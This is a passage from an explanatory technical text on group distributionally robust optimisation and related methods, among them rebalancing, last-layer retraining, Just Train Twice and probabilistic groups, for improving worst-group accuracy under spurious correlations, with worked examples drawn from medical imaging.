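Hu and colleagues still limited how far the proportions could move. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, removed the limit and applied the method to deep networks. Their uncertainty set contains every mixture of the training groups:

$$\mathcal{Q} = \Big\{\sum_g q_g P_g \;:\; q_g \ge 0,\; \sum_g q_g = 1\Big\}$$

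This is the set of all possible subpopulation shifts. Let $L_g(\theta)$ be the expected loss in group $g$. Under a mixture with weights $q_g$, the expected loss is the weighted average of the group losses, and no weighted average can exceed its largest member:

$$\sum_g q_g L_g(\theta) \;\le\; \sum_g q_g \max_h L_h(\theta) \;=\; \max_h L_h(\theta)$$

The two sides are equal when the worst group has all the weight. The worst mixture therefore consists of the worst group alone, and the objective becomes

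$$\min_\theta \max_g L_g(\theta).$$

Training replaces each group's expected loss with the average loss over its $n_g$ training cases. Group size affects the objective only through this average. A change to the model that greatly raises a small group's loss and slightly lowers everyone else's can reduce the ERM objective, but it increases the group DRO objective if the small group already has the highest loss.

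If a single group has the highest loss, reducing that loss improves the objective, even if other groups' losses rise, until another group's loss is equally high. Training therefore tends to end either with two or more groups tied for the highest loss or with one group whose loss cannot fall any further. The second outcome is a problem if that group is inherently hard to predict, because the other groups' losses then have no effect on the objective. Zhang and colleagues suggest minimising the average of the $k$ highest group losses instead.

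A hospital can use the model without knowing a patient's group, because the groups affect only the training. However, *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) points out that the validation cases need group labels as well as the training cases. The method protects only against new mixtures of the training groups. Wider sets of distributions exist, such as one in *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) that also allows shifts within groups.

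### The online algorithm

The maximum over groups is awkward to minimise directly, because the worst group can change from one step to the next. Sagawa and colleagues instead keep a weight $q_g$ for each group and update the weights and the model together. They start with equal weights and repeat four steps:

1. Pick a group at random, with the same probability for each, and draw a training case from it.
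2. Multiply the group's weight by $e^{\eta_q \ell}$, where $\ell$ is the model's loss on that case and $\eta_q$ is a step size.
3. Divide all the weights by their sum, so that they add up to one again.
4. Adjust the model's parameters to lower the loss on that case, in proportion to the group's weight: $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta_\theta\, q_g \nabla \ell$.

In practice, Sagawa and colleagues use small batches of cases. Computing the gradient $\nabla \ell$ takes most of the time in both group DRO and ordinary training, so group DRO runs less than 5% slower. They found that an earlier algorithm, which picked the group with the highest average loss at each step, could be unstable. Their gradual update avoids sudden jumps between groups.

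The update is easiest to follow in its full-batch form, as given by Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*. All the weights change at once, according to the groups' average losses:

$$q_g^{\text{new}} = \frac{q_g\, e^{\eta_q L_g}}{\sum_h q_h\, e^{\eta_q L_h}}$$

The images that Zech and colleagues pooled from NIH and Mount Sinai fall into four groups by hospital and diagnosis. Suppose a model relies partly on recognising the hospital, so its losses are higher for ill patients at NIH and healthy patients at Mount Sinai. The losses below are invented, but each group's share of the images is real. All four weights start at 0.25, and the step size is 1.

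| Group | Share of images | Loss | $e^{\text{loss}}$ | Weight after one update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH, no pneumonia | 71.7% | 0.2 | 1.22 | 0.18 |
| NIH, pneumonia | 0.9% | 0.9 | 2.46 | 0.36 |
| Mount Sinai, no pneumonia | 18.0% | 0.6 | 1.82 | 0.27 |
| Mount Sinai, pneumonia | 9.4% | 0.3 | 1.35 | 0.20 |

The starting weights are equal, so each new weight is the group's exponential divided by the sum of all four, 6.85. The two groups for which the hospital is misleading now have 62% of the weight. Under ERM, a group's weight is its share of the images, so pneumonia patients at NIH would have a weight of 0.009, about a fortieth of their weight here.

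If the losses stayed the same, ten updates would give the NIH pneumonia group 95% of the weight. In real training, the model improves on that group during those updates, so the group's loss falls and the other groups regain weight. A larger step size makes the weights change faster, and a step size of 10 would produce the same 95% in a single update.

### The convergence guarantee and fixed weights

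Sagawa and colleagues prove that the algorithm works when the loss is a convex function of the parameters, which means that it has no local minima other than the global one. Logistic regression satisfies this condition, but deep networks do not. Let $\varepsilon_T$ be the amount by which the worst-group loss exceeds the lowest possible value after $T$ steps, for a model whose parameters are averaged over those steps. With $m$ groups,

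$$\text{expected } \varepsilon_T \;\le\; m\sqrt{\frac{40\,(R^2 G^2 + M^2 \ln m)}{T}},$$

where $R$, $G$ and $M$ are upper limits on the size of the parameters, the gradient and the loss. Halving the bound takes four times as many steps.

Under this bound, the number of cases needed for a given precision grows with the number of groups $m$ in proportion to $m^2 \log m$. Going from 4 groups to 16, as happens when developers add sex and scanner type to drain and diagnosis, can therefore multiply the cases needed by 32. Zhang and colleagues reduced the growth to $m \log m$, which is close to the best any algorithm can achieve and lowers the factor to 8. Both results assume a fresh case at every step. When training reuses a limited set of cases, the guarantee covers the loss on those cases, not on new patients.

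Sagawa and colleagues prove that, in the convex case, the group DRO solution also minimises a weighted average of the group losses for some fixed set of weights. Using fixed weights is no simpler, though, because finding the right ones is as hard as solving the group DRO problem.

Without convexity there may be no such weights. Suppose that training can produce only three models, with these losses on two groups:

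| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Model B | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Model C | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Group DRO selects model C. If group 1 has weight $w$ and group 2 has weight $1-w$, the weighted loss is $1-w$ for model A, $w$ for model B and 0.6 for model C. Either $w$ or $1-w$ is at most 0.5, so model A or model B always has a lower weighted loss than model C. Sagawa and colleagues give a counterexample of this kind, in which group DRO has a worst-case loss of 0.6 and minimising the weighted loss gives a worst-case loss of 1.0 for every choice of weights.

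### When a network fits every training case

Many networks are overparameterised, meaning that they have more than enough parameters to fit every training case, including mislabelled ones. This undermines group DRO. Losses are never negative, so a group with share $\alpha_g$ of the data contributes at most the whole average loss $\bar L$. It follows that $\alpha_g L_g \le \bar L$, or

$$L_g \le \frac{\bar L}{\alpha_g}.$$

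If the smallest group makes up 1.2% of the data and the average training loss is 0.0001, that group's training loss is at most about 0.0083. As the average approaches zero, so does the loss in every group. A network that ERM has trained to this point has therefore nearly minimised the group DRO objective too. Each step of the group DRO algorithm would barely change the group weights, since every factor $e^{\eta_q L_g}$ is close to 1, or the network's parameters, since the gradients are close to zero whatever their weights.

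The group losses can still differ greatly on new patients. A network could learn that a drain means pneumothorax and then memorise the few training patients with a pneumothorax and no drain. Its training loss would be zero in all four groups, but it would miss pneumothoraces in new patients without a drain.

Zhai and colleagues prove the stronger result that reweighting often leads to the same model as ERM. The simplest case is a linear model with more parameters than training cases. Each training step adds a multiple of each training input to the parameters. The weights change the size of these multiples, but the update is always a combination of the training inputs.

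For example, suppose a single patient has inputs (1, 2) and outcome 5. If both of the model's parameters start at zero, training can only reach multiples of (1, 2). The only multiple that predicts the outcome correctly is (1, 2), because 1 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 5. Parameters of (5, 0) would also fit this patient, but training cannot reach them. Giving the patient more weight only gets the model to (1, 2) sooner. The same holds for many patients if their inputs are linearly independent, meaning that none is a linear combination of the others.

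The researchers checked this with a linear model of 784 parameters and six images of handwritten digits, five zeros and a one. ERM, fixed weights and group DRO all ended with the same parameters. For very wide networks with a squared loss, Zhai and colleagues prove that the predictions also become almost identical. A penalty on large parameters changes this only if it is strong enough to make the model fit the training data clearly worse.

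These theorems assume a linear model or an extremely wide network, and a very long training run. They provide little information about a network of ordinary width whose training stops early.

### Results with strong regularisation

Regularisation is any technique that stops a model from fitting its training data too closely. Sagawa and colleagues tried two forms. An $\ell_2$ penalty adds $\lambda\lVert\theta\rVert^2$ to the loss, which makes large parameters costly. Early stopping ends training after a few passes through the data. They tested both on three benchmarks, none of them medical:

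- Waterbirds has 4,795 training photographs of birds pasted onto new backgrounds. The label is waterbird or landbird, and 95% of the birds of each type appear on the matching background. The smallest group is 56 waterbirds on land.
- CelebA has 162,770 training photographs of celebrities. The label is blond or dark hair, and the spurious feature is gender. The smallest group is 1,387 blond men.
- MultiNLI has 206,175 training pairs of sentences. The model must decide whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Words such as "never" are more common in contradictions. The smallest group is 1,521 pairs in which the second sentence contains such a word but follows from the first.

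A waterbird on land is like a pneumothorax without a drain, because the label is right but the usual accompanying feature is missing. These were the worst-group accuracies on test data:

| Training | Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, until the data are fitted | ERM | 60.0% | 41.1% | 65.7% |
| | Group DRO | 76.9% | 41.1% | 66.4% |
| Strong $\ell_2$ penalty | ERM | 21.3% | 37.8% | – |
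| | Group DRO | 84.6% | 86.7% | – |
| Early stopping | ERM | 6.7% | 25.0% | 66.0% |
| | Group DRO | 86.0% | 88.3% | 77.7% |

With standard training, ERM and group DRO both reached a worst-group accuracy of at least 99% on the training data but did far worse on test data. Sagawa and colleagues conclude that group DRO brought no improvement in this setting. That is true of CelebA and nearly true of MultiNLI, but on Waterbirds group DRO's worst-group test accuracy was 16.9 points higher than ERM's. The two objectives agree once the training losses reach zero, but the networks may have followed different optimisation paths and learned different features. Zhai and colleagues' theorems do not rule this out for a network of ordinary width.

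The strong penalty was 10,000 times the usual one for Waterbirds and 1,000 times for CelebA. It stopped the networks from fitting every case, so the choice of objective now mattered. On the Waterbirds training data, worst-group accuracy was 35.7% for ERM and 97.5% for group DRO, and average accuracy was 97.6% and 99.1%. Sagawa and colleagues explain that ERM sacrifices the worst group to improve the average, but here its average accuracy was also lower than group DRO's. For MultiNLI, stronger penalties did not help, and only early stopping did.

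On Waterbirds, the penalty helped group DRO reach 84.6% but lowered ERM to 21.3%, from 60.0% with standard training. Group DRO's gain is 63.3 points over ERM with the penalty and 24.6 points over ERM with standard training, so reporting only the first comparison would be misleading.

Sagawa and colleagues also made a fairer comparison, in which they tuned the penalty and the stopping time separately for each method. They added a third method, which samples every group equally often but otherwise trains as usual. The table gives worst-group accuracy, with the standard error in brackets:

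| | ERM | Equal sampling | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7% (1.9) | 88.0% (1.3) | 91.4% (1.1) |
| CelebA | 47.8% (3.7) | 83.3% (2.8) | 88.9% (2.3) |
| MultiNLI | 66.4% (1.6) | 64.8% (1.6) | 77.7% (1.4) |

On the two image datasets, equal sampling alone achieved more than 85% of group DRO's gain over ERM. Group DRO's remaining lead is at most about two standard errors, which do not include variation between training runs. On MultiNLI, equal sampling did slightly worse than ERM, while group DRO did much better. Sagawa and colleagues think equal sampling overemphasised the rare group at the expense of the others. Group DRO can avoid this because it shifts weight away from a group once the model does well on it.

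Group DRO's average accuracy in this comparison was 1.4 to 3.5 points lower than ERM's. Whether that is a good trade in a hospital depends on which patients are in the worst group and how much an error would harm them.

The tuning relied on unusually good validation data. The Waterbirds validation set has 133 waterbirds on land, more than twice as many as the training set, because Sagawa and colleagues deliberately balanced the backgrounds. With the training set's proportions, it would have had about 14. If a model's true accuracy on such birds were 80%, an estimate from 14 of them would have a standard error of 11 points, which is too imprecise to choose between most penalties. A hospital that sets aside part of its own data for validation will usually have the same problem. Tuning on average accuracy is no substitute, because relying on a spurious feature can improve a model's performance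 on data from the training distribution, as *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves.

Group DRO can help even when the groups are defined imperfectly. In one experiment on CelebA, Sagawa and colleagues replaced gender with whether the person wore lipstick and added four irrelevant attributes, such as glasses, which made 64 groups. Group DRO trained on these groups reached 78.9% accuracy on the worst of the original four groups, compared with 86.7% when trained on the original groups and 37.8% for ERM. A hospital that has not recorded the spurious feature might therefore still benefit from defining groups by a closely related one.

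All these figures come from 2019 networks. In *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage* (2026), ERM's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and CelebA ranges from 20% to 84%, while the averages for robust methods range from 63% to 95%, so the network and training setup can matter as much as the objective. Regularisation is still important in newer models. *STaR-DRO* (2026) applies a related method to a 3-billion-parameter language model and reports that a stronger penalty narrowed the gap between the highest and lowest group losses from about 0.12 to 0.08.

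### Adjusting for group size

Even a regularised network generalises less well to small groups. On Waterbirds with the strong penalty, group DRO's accuracy was 15.4 points lower on test data than on training data for the smallest group, but only 1.0 point lower for the largest. Two groups can therefore have the same training loss under group DRO even though the model will perform much worse on one of them in use.

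The expected loss on new cases is the training loss plus a generalisation gap:

$$L_g^{\text{test}} = L_g^{\text{train}} + \delta_g$$

Training should minimise the largest value of this sum, but $\delta_g$ is unknown. For a fixed model, statistics gives its typical size. If individual losses in the group have standard deviation $s$, the average of $n_g$ independent losses typically differs from its expected value by about $s/\sqrt{n_g}$. A trained model has already adapted to these cases, so its gap is larger, and a more flexible model adapts more. Sagawa and colleagues combine all of this in one constant $C$, which they tune on validation data, and estimate the gap as $C/\sqrt{n_g}$. This is a rule of thumb and not an exact bound. The adjusted objective is

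$$\min_\theta \max_g \left\{ L_g^{\text{train}}(\theta) + \frac{C}{\sqrt{n_g}} \right\}.$$

On Waterbirds the best value was $C = 2$. *Penalty-Based First-Order Methods for Bilevel Optimization with Minimax and Constrained Lower-Level Problems* (2026) lists the sizes of the two waterbird groups, from which the adjustments follow:

| | Waterbirds on land | Waterbirds on water |
|---|---|---|
| Training cases | 56 | 1,057 |
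| Adjustment, $2/\sqrt{n_g}$ | 0.27 | 0.06 |
| Training loss (invented) | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Adjusted loss | 0.32 | 0.26 |

Without the adjustment, the algorithm would shift weight to the waterbirds on water, whose training loss is four times that of the waterbirds on land. The adjusted loss is higher for the waterbirds on land until their training loss is about 0.2 lower than that of the other group.

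The adjustment raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy rose only from 86.7% to 87.8%. The smallest CelebA group has 1,387 cases, so with the same $C$ its adjustment would be 0.05. Too large a $C$ does harm. On Waterbirds, $C = 4$ improved performance on the small groups but worsened it on the large ones.

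The adjustment cannot replace regularisation. The amount it adds to each group's loss does not depend on the model's parameters, so it changes the groups' weights but not the gradient within each group. If the network already fits every training case, those gradients are close to zero, and giving one more weight makes little difference. The adjustment would have no effect in ERM, where it would add the same constant to every model's average loss. Group size is also only one reason to adjust a group's loss, and other adjustments account for how common the outcome is.

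### Why larger models can do worse

In a follow-up, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, examined what happens as a model grows. They used fixed weights that give every group the same total influence, which are easier to analyse than group DRO's changing ones. Larger models had lower average error but higher worst-group error:

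| | Small model | Model large enough to fit every case |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA, worst-group error | 25.6% | More than 60% |
| Waterbirds, worst-group error | 26.6% | 42.4% at best |

The small models had a worst-group training error of 12.4% on CelebA and 17.7% on Waterbirds. They could not memorise the exceptions, so they had to learn features that worked in every group.

A large model could use those features too and memorise whatever they fail to explain. Sagawa and colleagues argue that it tends not to, because training favours the solution that requires the least memorisation. They demonstrated this with 3,000 artificial cases, each with 100 core features and 100 spurious ones. The spurious features revealed the attribute almost without error, and the attribute matched the label in 90% of cases. The core features were much noisier, and from their distribution one can calculate that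 even the best use of them gets about 16% of cases wrong. The two strategies then compare as follows:

| Features used | Cases left to memorise |
|---|---|
| Spurious | 300 (those in which attribute and label do not match) |
| Core | About 480 (those in which noise hides the label) |

Relying on the spurious features therefore takes less memorisation. In the experiment, worst-group error was about 55% for very large models, compared with 28.5% for the best small one. Larger models no longer did worse when the informative spurious features were replaced with pure noise, or when attribute and label matched in only half of the cases. With half matching, a model relying on the spurious features would have had to memorise 1,500 cases.

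A theorem makes the argument precise for a linear model that can memorise individual cases using a large number of extra noise features. Memorising a case requires large parameters on those features, so the squared size of the parameters grows with the number of exceptions, $n_{\min}$, if the model uses the spurious feature, and with the total number of cases, $n$, if it uses the core feature. Logistic regression without a penalty converges to the smallest parameters that separate the classes, whether or not the groups have different weights. When exceptions are rare enough, that solution relies on the spurious feature and its worst-group error is at least two thirds. A model without the noise features can keep that error below a quarter. The theorem requires at least 2,000 ordinary cases for each exception, far more than in any of the experiments, so it proves that the effect can occur but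 not how often.

If memorisation is the problem, discarding ordinary cases should help because it leaves fewer noisy ones to memorise. Sagawa and colleagues cut every CelebA group to the size of the smallest, keeping only 3.4% of the data. A large model trained on this subset had a worst-group error of 15.1%, compared with 25.6% for the small model trained on all the data with fixed weights. The two models had almost the same average error, at 11.1% and 11.3% respectively.

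These results do not mean that hospitals should avoid large models. In *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021) varied the size of image and language networks trained with plain ERM and found that larger ones did no worse on the worst group. This is consistent with the follow-up, where ERM did badly on the worst group at every size and increasing the size did harm only when training gave more weight to the rare groups.

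Larger networks did better on the worst group of Waterbirds and MultiNLI if they had been pretrained on other data, but size made no difference to networks trained from scratch. Larger pretrained networks may already contain better core features, which would leave fewer cases to memorise. Pham and colleagues recommend larger pretrained networks for developers who have no group labels. Where group labels exist, they recommend group DRO, which generally did better than ERM on the worst group in their experiments.

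## Rebalancing, last-layer retraining and training without group labels

Group DRO adjusts each group's weight throughout training. Simpler methods balance the groups once, either in the whole training set or only for the network's last layer. Other methods do not need group labels for the training cases. They use high losses or a few labelled examples to guess which cases are rare.

### Balancing the groups

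A developer with group labels can balance the training data in two ways. Subsampling randomly discards cases from the larger groups until every group is the same size as the smallest. Equal sampling, which Sagawa and colleagues also tried, keeps all the cases but samples those from smaller groups more often. Multiplying each case's loss by the inverse of its group's size has the same effect, on average, as equal sampling.

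Subsampling can discard most of the data. In the X-rays that Zech and colleagues pooled from NIH and Mount Sinai, the smallest group is the 1,353 NIH images with pneumonia. Cutting all four groups to that size would leave 5,412 images, or 3.5% of the total.

Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, compared these methods with group DRO. They used Waterbirds, CelebA, MultiNLI and CivilComments, a set of online comments in which the label is whether a comment is toxic and the attribute is whether it mentions an identity such as a religion. They tried 50 random settings for each method and kept the one with the highest worst-group accuracy on validation data. These were the worst-group accuracies on test data:

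| | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 85.5% | 79.7% | 67.6% | 61.3% | 73.5% |
| Equal sampling of classes | 86.1% | 82.9% | 68.0% | 67.5% | 76.2% |
| Equal sampling of groups | 87.6% | 84.3% | 69.6% | 72.0% | 78.4% |
| Subsampling of groups | 89.1% | 85.6% | 68.9% | 71.8% | 78.8% |
| Group DRO | 87.1% | 86.9% | 78.0% | 69.9% | 80.5% |

Group DRO's lead over subsampling comes entirely from MultiNLI. On the other three datasets, subsampling averages 82.2% and group DRO 81.3%. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that because few MultiNLI sentences contain the spurious words, the harm from discarding data outweighs the benefit of balancing. ERM also did far better in this comparison than in the experiments of Sagawa and colleagues, where it reached 63.7% on Waterbirds. Much of the advantage usually credited to robust methods may therefore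 come from tuning them more carefully than ERM.

Subsampling depends less on regularisation than the other methods do. With only weak regularisation, average worst-group accuracy fell by 12.0 points for equal sampling and 10.3 for group DRO, but by 1.5 for subsampling. Weights make little difference to a network that can fit every training case, but subsampling removes some of the cases it would otherwise fit.

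When training stops early, equal sampling resembles subsampling, since the network has seen the rare cases repeatedly but many of the common ones not at all. By Idrissi and colleagues' formula, one pass over CelebA with equal sampling reaches about 44% of the images in the two largest groups. (They give this figure for three passes, for which the formula yields 83%.)

### Refitting only the last layer

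A network can rely on a spurious feature and still have learned the core features. Kirichenko (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, proposes a method called deep feature reweighting for this situation:

1. Train a network with ERM as usual.
2. Take a small set of cases with group labels, preferably ones the network has not trained on, and subsample it so that all groups are the same size.
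3. Run these cases through the network and record the features that reach its last layer.
4. Fit a new last layer to these features with logistic regression, and leave the rest of the network unchanged.

Last-layer retraining needs few group labels and takes minutes. To see why it can work, suppose a network has one feature for the visible edge of a collapsed lung and another for a chest drain. The edge is visible in 80% of patients with a pneumothorax and 10% of those without. A drain is present in 80% and 5% respectively, and the two features are independent within each diagnosis. A visible edge then multiplies the odds of a pneumothorax by 8, while the absence of a drain multiplies them by 0.21. For an untreated patient, with a visible edge but no drain, the odds therefore rise only 1.7-fold. In the balanced set used for retraining, drains are equally common with and without a pneumothorax,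 so the new last layer gives them no weight and the same patient's odds rise eightfold.

The balanced set also contains as many ill patients as healthy ones, so the refitted model overestimates the risk wherever fewer than half of patients are ill. Its predicted odds need the same correction for prevalence as those of a model transferred between hospitals.

Retraining only the last layer cannot recover a core feature that earlier layers have discarded. In *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024) point out that networks sometimes discard key attributes before the last layer. They instead fit the new classifier to selected features from all layers, and report significant gains in worst-group accuracy on several benchmarks.

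The benefit also depends on the kind of shift. Yang and colleagues compared balancing only the classifier with balancing only the training of the features. The table shows the change in worst-group accuracy relative to ERM, in percentage points, for datasets grouped by their main kind of shift:

| Main kind of shift | Balanced classifier | Balanced features |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation | +8.1 | −0.3 |
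| Class imbalance | +11.9 | −0.2 |
| Attribute imbalance | 0.0 | +1.1 |
| Attributes absent from training | −0.4 | −0.4 |

ERM's features were therefore good enough for the first two kinds of shift, where the problem was how the last layer weighted them. Neither form of balancing helped with attributes absent from training, which is the situation a model faces at a new hospital.

The balanced set must also be large enough and new to the network. Delzer and Bender, in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, refitted networks on as few as eight cases per group, taken from the original training data. Most of the networks already classified all 32 cases correctly, so the loss was close to zero and the last layer barely changed. For microscope images of ovarian follicles, they had 93 cases per group, and the network initially classified only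 81.6% of them correctly. Refitting raised worst-group accuracy on test images from 48.1% to 70.8%.

### Training on the cases with the highest loss

If nobody has recorded the groups, a developer can look for cases on which the model does badly. Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) DRO minimises the average loss of the worst-served fraction $\alpha$ of the training cases, where the developer chooses $\alpha$. Each training step has three parts:

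1. Calculate the loss of every case in the batch.
2. Keep the fraction $\alpha$ with the highest losses.
3. Adjust the model to lower the average loss of those cases.

This is distributionally robust optimisation with a limit on each case's weight. With $n$ training cases, weights $q_i$ and losses $\ell_i$, the objective is

$$\min_\theta \max_q \sum_{i=1}^n q_i\,\ell_i(\theta), \qquad 0 \le q_i \le \frac{1}{\alpha n}, \quad \sum_i q_i = 1.$$

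The maximum is at least as high as the average loss of any group that makes up a share $\alpha$ or more of the data. That average comes from giving each of the group's $n_g$ cases the weight $1/n_g$ and all other cases zero, and these weights respect the limit because $n_g \ge \alpha n$. A low CVaR therefore guarantees a low average training loss for every group at least that large, including groups nobody has thought of. But protecting a group with a 1% share requires an $\alpha$ of 1%, and the model then trains on very few cases at a time.

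*Just Train Twice* (2021) describes a method that uses mistakes instead of a continuous ranking of losses:

1. Train a model with ERM for a few passes through the data.
2. List the training cases that it gets wrong.
3. Repeat each of these cases $\lambda$ times in the training set.
4. Train a new model on the enlarged set with ERM.

The idea is that a briefly trained model relies on the easiest correlation, so its mistakes are mostly cases where that correlation fails. *Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels* (2022) notes that the method can fail if the first model overfits, because a model that has memorised the training set leaves few misclassified cases to repeat. The length of the first training run and $\lambda$ both need tuning. Idrissi and colleagues tried $\lambda$ from 4 to 100, but Just Train Twice averaged 74.1% worst-group accuracy on their four datasets,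 compared with 73.5% for ERM.

Yang and colleagues trained and tuned their methods without group labels. Across 12 datasets, worst-group accuracy averaged 59.9% for ERM, 60.1% for Just Train Twice and 57.8% for CVaR DRO.

### Other causes of a high loss

A case can have a high loss because it belongs to a rare group, because its label is wrong, or because nothing in the record predicts the outcome. Methods that upweight high-loss cases treat all three alike. For example, suppose that a training set of 10,000 cases contains the following:

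| | Cases | Loss of each |
|---|---|---|
| Rare group | 300 | 2.0 |
| Wrong label | 200 | 3.0 |
| All others | 9,500 | 0.1 |

CVaR DRO with an $\alpha$ of 3% trains on the 300 cases with the highest losses. These consist of all 200 wrongly labelled cases and only 100 from the rare group, so two thirds of the cases the model learns from have wrong labels. Unpredictable outcomes cause the same problem. The robust model in the previous section that overestimated patients' risk of death fivefold was trained using CVaR DRO with an $\alpha$ of 20%.

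Wrong labels remain a problem even when the attribute is known, because a wrong label puts a case in the wrong group. Waterbirds has 3,498 landbirds on land and 56 waterbirds on land. If 1% of the labels were wrong, about 35 of those landbirds would be counted as waterbirds on land and make up nearly 40% of that group. Group DRO, equal sampling and subsampling would all give these errors far more influence than ERM does.

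In *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Invariant Representation Learning for Addressing Subgroup Underrepresentation*, Kumar, Shrestha and colleagues (2023) examined which medical images such methods select. In a set of skin photographs from the ISIC image archive, bandages appeared only next to benign lesions. The researchers created a rare group by pasting bandages onto a few images of malignant lesions. They then trained a network with ERM and listed the images on which it did badly, as Just Train Twice does. Only 1.05% to 2.75% of the listed images showed malignant lesions with a bandage.

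If a rare group makes up 1% of the images, and the network misclassifies half of that group and 20% of all other images, the rare group accounts for only 2.5% of the mistakes. The benchmarks on which Just Train Twice does well have a clear label and one dominant shortcut, whereas skin lesions are hard to classify even without a shortcut. Worst-group accuracy in this experiment was 55.0% for Just Train Twice and 55.6% for ERM.

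Group DRO reached a worst-group accuracy of 76.0%. It moved weight to the two groups without bandages rather than to the rare group, because the network quickly fitted the rare group and the loss there fell. Adjusting for group size moved the weight to the rare group and raised worst-group accuracy to 78.6%. Refitting the last layer on balanced data raised accuracy in the rare group even more, from 55.6% to 86.5%, but another group then had the lowest accuracy, at 75.8%.

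Kumar and colleagues' remedy still depends on group labels. They train a second classifier to recognise the bandage from the network's features, and train the features to make that classifier fail. At the same time, they train the disease classifier with group DRO, so that the features are less likely to preserve traces of the bandage. Finally, they refit the last layer on a balanced validation set. Worst-group accuracy was 80.0%, only slightly better than with adjusted group DRO, whose result varied by about a percentage point between runs.

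Kim, Jo and Chae (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Survival Models under Subpopulation Shift and Outlier Contamination*, address outliers without group labels. Their method discards suspicious cases before it looks for the worst-served ones. For an ordinary loss it works in three steps:

1. Remove the fraction $\varepsilon$ of the cases with the highest losses.
2. Of the remaining cases, select the fraction $\alpha$ with the highest losses.
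3. Adjust the model to lower the average loss of the selected cases, then start again.

In the example above, an $\varepsilon$ of 2% removes the 200 wrongly labelled cases. The 3% of the remaining 9,800 with the highest losses are 294 cases, all from the rare group. This works only because the wrongly labelled cases have higher losses than the rare group. If the two losses were swapped, trimming would remove 200 of the 300 rare-group cases, and 194 of the 294 selected cases would be wrongly labelled. The developer must also guess $\varepsilon$.

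Survival models, which predict how long patients live, need a more complicated version. The usual Cox model compares each patient who dies with everyone still under observation at that time, so each patient's loss depends on the others and patients have no fixed ranking by loss. Kim and colleagues therefore gradually update two sets of weights, one to play down likely outliers and the other to emphasise the worst-served patients among the rest. They report that their method substantially improved worst-group performance on two standard survival datasets and remained stable when trained on simulated data with outliers, where an earlier robust method trained erratically.

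Jo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise*, reweight the training cases without using their losses. They start from a small validation set with correct labels and known groups, and build a reference set from it in which the rare groups have more weight. They then match the training data to the reference set so that the total difference in features is as small as possible, matching cases only to others with the same label. This gives each training case a score $f_i$, which is high if the case is hard to match, and its weight is proportional to $e^{-f_i/\tau}$. A smaller $\tau$ makes the weights more unequal.

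A healthy patient wrongly labelled as ill looks unlike the ill patients in the reference set and so gets little weight. Jo and colleagues report that this weighting works even when the wrong labels are concentrated in the rare groups. Correcting labels by comparing each case with its nearest neighbours does much worse in that setting, presumably because many of the neighbours are mislabelled too.

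### Estimating the groups

With group labels for a small sample, a developer can estimate them for the rest. Ghosal and Li (2023), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Probabilistic Group*, keep the uncertainty in these estimates instead of forcing each case into one group. Their method, PG-DRO, has three steps:

1. Train a classifier on the labelled sample to recognise the attribute, such as a chest drain.
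2. Use it to estimate, for every training case $i$, the probability $p_{ig}$ of belonging to each group $g$. The diagnosis is known, so only groups with that diagnosis get a probability above zero.
3. Train the model with group DRO, but let each case count towards a group in proportion to its probability.

The objective, with the adjustment for group size, is

$$\min_\theta \max_g \left\{ \frac{1}{\tilde n_g} \sum_i p_{ig}\,\ell_i(\theta) + \frac{C}{\sqrt{\tilde n_g}} \right\}, \qquad \tilde n_g = \sum_i p_{ig}.$$

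If a patient with a pneumothorax has a 70% probability of a drain, the loss counts with a weight of 0.7 in the group with drains and 0.3 in the group without. When every probability is 0 or 1, the objective is that of ordinary group DRO. Ghosal and Li list these worst-group accuracies, some of them taken from earlier work:

| | Group labels used | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | None | 63.2% | 47.2% |
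| CVaR DRO | Validation set | 75.9% | 64.4% |
| Just Train Twice | Validation set | 86.7% | 81.1% |
| PG-DRO | Validation set | 91.0% | 90.0% |
| PG-DRO | 5% of validation set | 89.2% | 89.4% |
| Group DRO | Training and validation sets | 90.7% | 88.7% |

PG-DRO's lead over group DRO is within the variation between runs, but PG-DRO needed far fewer labels. On CelebA, it used labels for 988 images (5% of the validation set), whereas group DRO used labels for 182,637. PG-DRO may work less well on hospital data. A drain classifier trained on typical patients could learn to recognise the pneumothorax instead of the drain. It would then assign patients with an untreated pneumothorax to the group with drains, and those are the patients the method is meant to protect.

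Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ProME*, infer groups without any labelled attribute in the training data:

1. Train the network briefly and average the features of each class, which gives a typical example, or prototype, of the class.
2. For each training case, calculate how much closer it is to its own class's prototype than to the other one. This difference is its margin.
3. Split the training set at the median margin into two halves.
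4. Continue training with a penalty that discourages features whose relationship to the label differs between the halves, and save copies of the network along the way.
5. Refit the last layer of each copy on group-balanced validation data, and keep the copy with the highest worst-group accuracy after refitting.

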